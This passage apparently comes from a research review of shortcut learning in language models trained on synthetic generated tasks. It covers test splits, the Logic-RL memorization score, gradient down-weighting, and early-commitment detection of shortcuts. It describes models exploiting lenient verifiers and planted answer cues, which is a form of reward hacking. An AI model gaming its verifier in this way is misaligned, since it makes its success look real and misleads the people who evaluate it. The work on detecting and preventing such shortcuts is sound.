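If a generator produces 500 problems from each of 20 templates and the programmer holds out a random tenth for testing, about 50 problems from each template end up in the test set and the rest in training. *SerenAI* (2026) warns that such random splits can overestimate generalization. Holding out whole templates or rules gives a more demanding test.

The test can differ from training in its difficulty, its wording or its underlying rule. *OMEGA* (2025) includes a split by difficulty, which trains models on mathematics problems up to a set complexity and tests them above it. Wang and colleagues tested ScaleLogic models in a similar way, and the two models trained on the deepest problems fell to roughly chance at about three times their training depth. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) keeps the reasoning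 steps and changes the story template around them. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) changes the rule. Its models must find inputs that produce a given output, and they train on 18 functions and are tested on 6 others.

Held-out templates can't expose a pattern that all the templates share. If one programmer wrote 20 templates asking who is oldest and always listed the oldest person first, a model that copies the first name would answer all of them correctly. *ReasonSTL* (2026), which trains models to translate written requirements into formal logic, therefore adds about 200 test items that people wrote without the generator's templates. Such items may be harder than templated ones, which complicates comparing scores on the two. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) makes this point about its own test on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which differ from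 its training tasks in both source and difficulty.

Small edits to a problem avoid the change in difficulty. *Logic-RL* (2025) measures memorization this way, with the score

accuracy on training problems · (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of solved problems that the model still solves after a small change. A model with an accuracy of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.7 scores 0.27. The result depends on what the edit changes. New names in the age problems would leave the oldest person first, so the model that copies the first name would have perfect consistency and a memorization score of 0. *SerenAI* instead proposes edits that make the superficial pattern produce the wrong answer, which is the equivalent of moving the coin.

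### Verifiers that recheck the answer

The programmer can also make the verifier stricter. The renaming check that Helff and colleagues built into the reward kept their model from learning to list trains. Such a check works only when the verifier can apply the answer to another problem, as it can with a rule or a program. The answer to a ScaleLogic problem is a single statement, so a lucky guess would remain correct if the verifier renamed Tina and "sakot" in both the problem and the answer. Tasks like this depend on the controls in the generator instead.

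A verifier could also test the model's rule on new trains labelled by the generator's rule. This would catch models that describe each train without naming it. But several rules may fit the few trains the model saw, so this check would reject some answers that were reasonable given the evidence.

### Down-weighting suspicious examples

If the cue is unknown or the data can't be changed, a developer can try to reduce the cue's influence during training. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares each training example's gradient, which determines how the example would change the model's parameters, with the gradient from a small validation set in which only the true rule gives the answers.

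Let A be the cosine similarity between the two gradients, and R the share of the example's gradient that comes from the answer and not from the reasoning before it. With the settings in the study, the example's shortcut score and its weight in training are

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = e^(−3S)

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.8 has a score of 0.7 and a weight of about 0.12. One with A = 0.4 and R = 0.4 keeps its full weight.

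A further step, called gradient surgery, changes the direction of the update. When R is high, it halves the part of the gradient that comes from the answer. When A is below 0.3, it removes the component along the validation gradient. This removal makes sense when A is negative, because the component would make the model worse on the validation set, but when A is between 0 and 0.3, the component would have helped.

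Cao and colleagues tested the method on three small synthetic tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. In the training data, 70% of examples followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule. On test problems where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, average accuracy across the tasks was 19.4% with ordinary training and 87.9% with the full method. Down-weighting alone reached 40.1% and surgery alone 40.5%. The best competing method on this measure, which discarded examples the model was already very confident about, reached 54.6%.

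The results are hard to extend to deployed language models because the network had about 3.2 million parameters and learned from labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning. In the study's search over settings, the chosen values scored 74.2% on the contradicting problems, compared with 87.9% in the main result, and the paper does not explain the difference. The method also needs a validation set without the shortcut. A programmer who can generate one could usually fix the training generator instead, so the method is more useful for data that someone else produced.

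### Early commitment to an answer

A model that takes a shortcut may know its answer before it has written any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used this to detect shortcuts in the models they had trained on numbered questions and with a lenient verifier. They cut off a reply after each reasoning step, inserted a marker that makes the model answer at once, and recorded how concentrated its probabilities for the next token were. They measured concentration as negative entropy:

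Σ p · log p

The negative entropy of the model's token distribution is −1.39 (using natural logarithms) when four tokens are equally likely, and −0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. The detection score is the area under the curve of negative entropy over the whole reply. It was typically higher for shortcuts because the model was confident from the start.

The table compares the method with two others for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. TRACE samples eight answers at each cut-off point, and the other method has GPT-4o read the written reasoning. The figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged replies that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flags. A perfect detector scores 1.

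| Task and shortcut | Early commitment | TRACE | GPT-4o as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answer suggested by "a Stanford professor" | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Maths, question numbered with its answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Maths, lenient verifier | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Code, answer suggested by "a Stanford professor" | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, solution placed at the start | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
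| Code, lenient verifier | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The method took about 0.35 seconds per maths question, compared with 3.8 for TRACE. It was weaker on code, where answers are longer and the first token is less predictive of the rest.

A model may be confident early because a question is easy, so early confidence doesn't prove that it used a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues used only challenging maths questions, so their results don't show how many false alarms easier questions would cause. They also set the decision threshold on examples whose shortcuts they already knew. Their method requires the model's token probabilities, whereas the renaming test requires only the final answer. All the models they tested had 3 or 4 billion parameters.

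### Transfer from many generators

Variety across generators might discourage shortcuts that work in only one of them, but researchers have mostly measured whether the resulting skills transfer. Transfer doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a model could learn something general from a task and still use a shortcut within it.

*RLVE* reports that adding generators improved performance on environments the model had never trained on. It contrasts this with an earlier study that found a similar gain but did not guarantee that the test problems came from unseen environments. *GlyphBench* (2026) similarly separates learning within its text-based games, which it measures with new seeds, from transfer, which it measures with outside reasoning tests.

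Skills learned on very artificial tasks can transfer to real ones. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents on template-written articles about fictional worlds that share no people or facts with real sources, and the agents improved at real-world search. Like ScaleLogic's invented words, a fictional world prevents a model from answering from general knowledge.

The kind of task matters as well as the amount of training. In ScaleLogic, models trained on plain if-then rules levelled off at about 52% on the outside benchmarks, while those trained on the richest logic reached 60%. Models trained on 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, levelled off at about 54% as the puzzles grew.

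Transfer between interactive environments is smaller and sometimes negative. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models in some environments and tested them in others. In unseen environments, 3-billion-parameter models gained an average of 3.32 points and 7-billion-parameter models gained 3.44, much less than in their training environments. After training on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the 7-billion-parameter models lost an average of 3.23 points in other environments, and their score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25.
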